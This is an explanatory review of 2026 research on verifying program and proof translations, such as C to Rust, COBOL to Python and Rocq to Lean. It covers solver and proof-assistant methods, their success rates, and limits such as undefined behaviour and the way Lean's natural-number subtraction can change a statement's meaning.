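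When no proof covers rounding, a tester can estimate how often it matters. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the labels that a model predicts before and after a compiler optimises it. They draw random variations of an input until they can decide, with a limited risk of error, whether the labels differ on at most one variation in a thousand. Of 840 checks, 817 found a rate within this limit, 4 found a higher rate and 19 were inconclusive. The results hold only for variations drawn in the same way. The checks also compare only labels, so a model whose confidence in the right label fell from 90 to 60 percent would still pass.

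### Proofs for ordinary programs

C and Rust represent data differently, so a proof must first define what counts as the same value. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) compile both programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers use. One of their example programs looks for duplicates in a list by sorting a copy and comparing neighbouring elements. The C copy is a plain array, while the Rust copy is a record that contains a pointer to the data. The proof treats both as the same abstract list and describes each language's sorting function by what it does to that list.

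An AI agent writes the proof, and Rocq, a *proof assistant*, checks every step and rejects the proof if it finds a mistake, so nobody has to trust the agent. The result still depends on the formal definition of LLVM IR and on the descriptions of library functions such as sorting.

The agent proves *refinement*, which means that the C program could also have done anything the Rust program can do. This differs from equivalence when the C program's behaviour is undefined, such as when it writes past the end of an array. Any behaviour in Rust then counts as correct, so the Rust program may stop with an error instead of reproducing the memory bug. But if the C program happened to return something useful on that input, and users relied on it, the proof doesn't guarantee that the Rust program will return the same thing.

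Kim and colleagues applied the method to language-model translations of 519 C programs from an existing benchmark. They proved 486 correct, found three wrong and left 30 undecided. A translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Two earlier tools had missed all three errors. One of them checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it cannot rule out errors beyond that limit. The new method has no such limit, but it handles only programs with a single public function. The largest real-world case they describe is a small image-compression library.

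In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) used a solver to check Rust translations of small C programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The solver looked for inputs on which the two versions return different values, store different data or report different events. It proved equivalence for 109 of 115 translations and partly proved it for three more. The other three were too complex to analyse.

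A counterexample shows that two programs differ, but not which one is wrong. One C program had room for a 16-byte command name, but it used the size of the name's memory address, 8 bytes, as the limit and cut off longer names. The Rust library always returns the full name, so the correct translation differs from its source. Heimdall uses a language model to classify each such difference as a bad translation or an old bug. The process uncovered nine bugs in the C programs, and their developers have fixed eight. Because of such cases, the proofs cover only runs in which the source has none of the safety errors on a stated list.

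Solvers can also prove that translations of business software are equivalent, but they succeed less often. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL to Python with fixed rules and checks the result with a solver. On 291 COBOL programs from independent authors, it proved 153 translations equivalent (52.6 percent) and partly verified 66, while its process failed on the other 72. In an earlier comparison, a language model translated COBOL directly, and the solver found errors in its translations of 30 of 94 independently written programs. The model did much better on programs the researchers had generated, so testing only on those would have been misleading.

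Proofs have covered much larger programs when the translator is an ordinary compiler. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* reviews a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,500 lines of C. When the compiler made few optimisations, the method verified all but three functions. At a higher optimisation level, it verified 145 of 225 functions. Another method handled embedded programs of up to 74,000 lines, but only at low optimisation and without dynamic memory. Rearranged code is harder to match with its source, and a language model that writes natural Rust may rearrange a lot. None of these proofs covers nearly as much code as Bun's half million lines.

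### When the translation is a theorem

AI agents now translate proofs as well as programs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents moved a verified C compiler from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean, in six weeks. It warns that Lean may accept a proof of a wrongly translated statement. Lean checks that a proof fits its statement, but it doesn't compare the statement with the Rocq original.

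*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) measured how often accepted statements keep their meaning. Five language models tried to translate 316 competition problems into Lean from each of three other proof assistants, making 4,740 attempts in total. The models left the proofs blank, so Lean's type checker tested only whether each statement was well formed, and it accepted 322.

A translated statement can pass the type checker and still be weaker than the original. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose the conclusion of the original theorem is *x* − *y* = 0 for integers, which means *x* equals *y*. If the translation uses natural numbers, the same formula means only that *x* is no larger than *y*.

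To detect such changes, Wu and colleagues compared each accepted statement *G* with a reference statement *R* of the same problem in Lean. They first assumed *G* and tried to prove *R*, then assumed *R* and tried to prove *G*:

| What Lean could prove | Translations |
|---|---|
| Both directions | 174 (54.0%) |
| Only that the reference implies the translation | 16 (5.0%) |
| Only that the translation implies the reference | 0 |
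| Neither direction | 132 (41.0%) |

The search for these proofs must be deliberately limited. Any two theorems imply each other, because one can prove either without assuming the other. With an unrestricted search, Pythagoras's theorem would count as equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The check therefore allows only simple proof steps and requires each proof to use the assumed statement.

As a result, the check also misses real equivalences. One reference builds a five-digit number from a list of its digits, and the translation writes it as 10,000*A* + 1,000*M* + 100*C* + 10. These are the same number, but the search could prove only one direction of the equivalence. In 26 other cases, the check failed because the software could not extract the statement properly.

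Even Wu and colleagues' example of a translation that changes the meaning seems to be equivalent to the reference. The reference concludes that *x* − *y* = 14,238 for integers, and the translation uses natural numbers. Natural-number subtraction returns 0 when the true difference is negative and otherwise matches integer subtraction, so it returns 14,238 only if that is the true difference. The two conclusions are therefore equivalent. This makes the 174 a minimum, and the number of translations that changed the meaning is unknown.

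Type checking is still a poor way to compare the models. The type checker accepted 128 statements from Qwen3-235B and 74 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the two-way check confirmed 62 from each.
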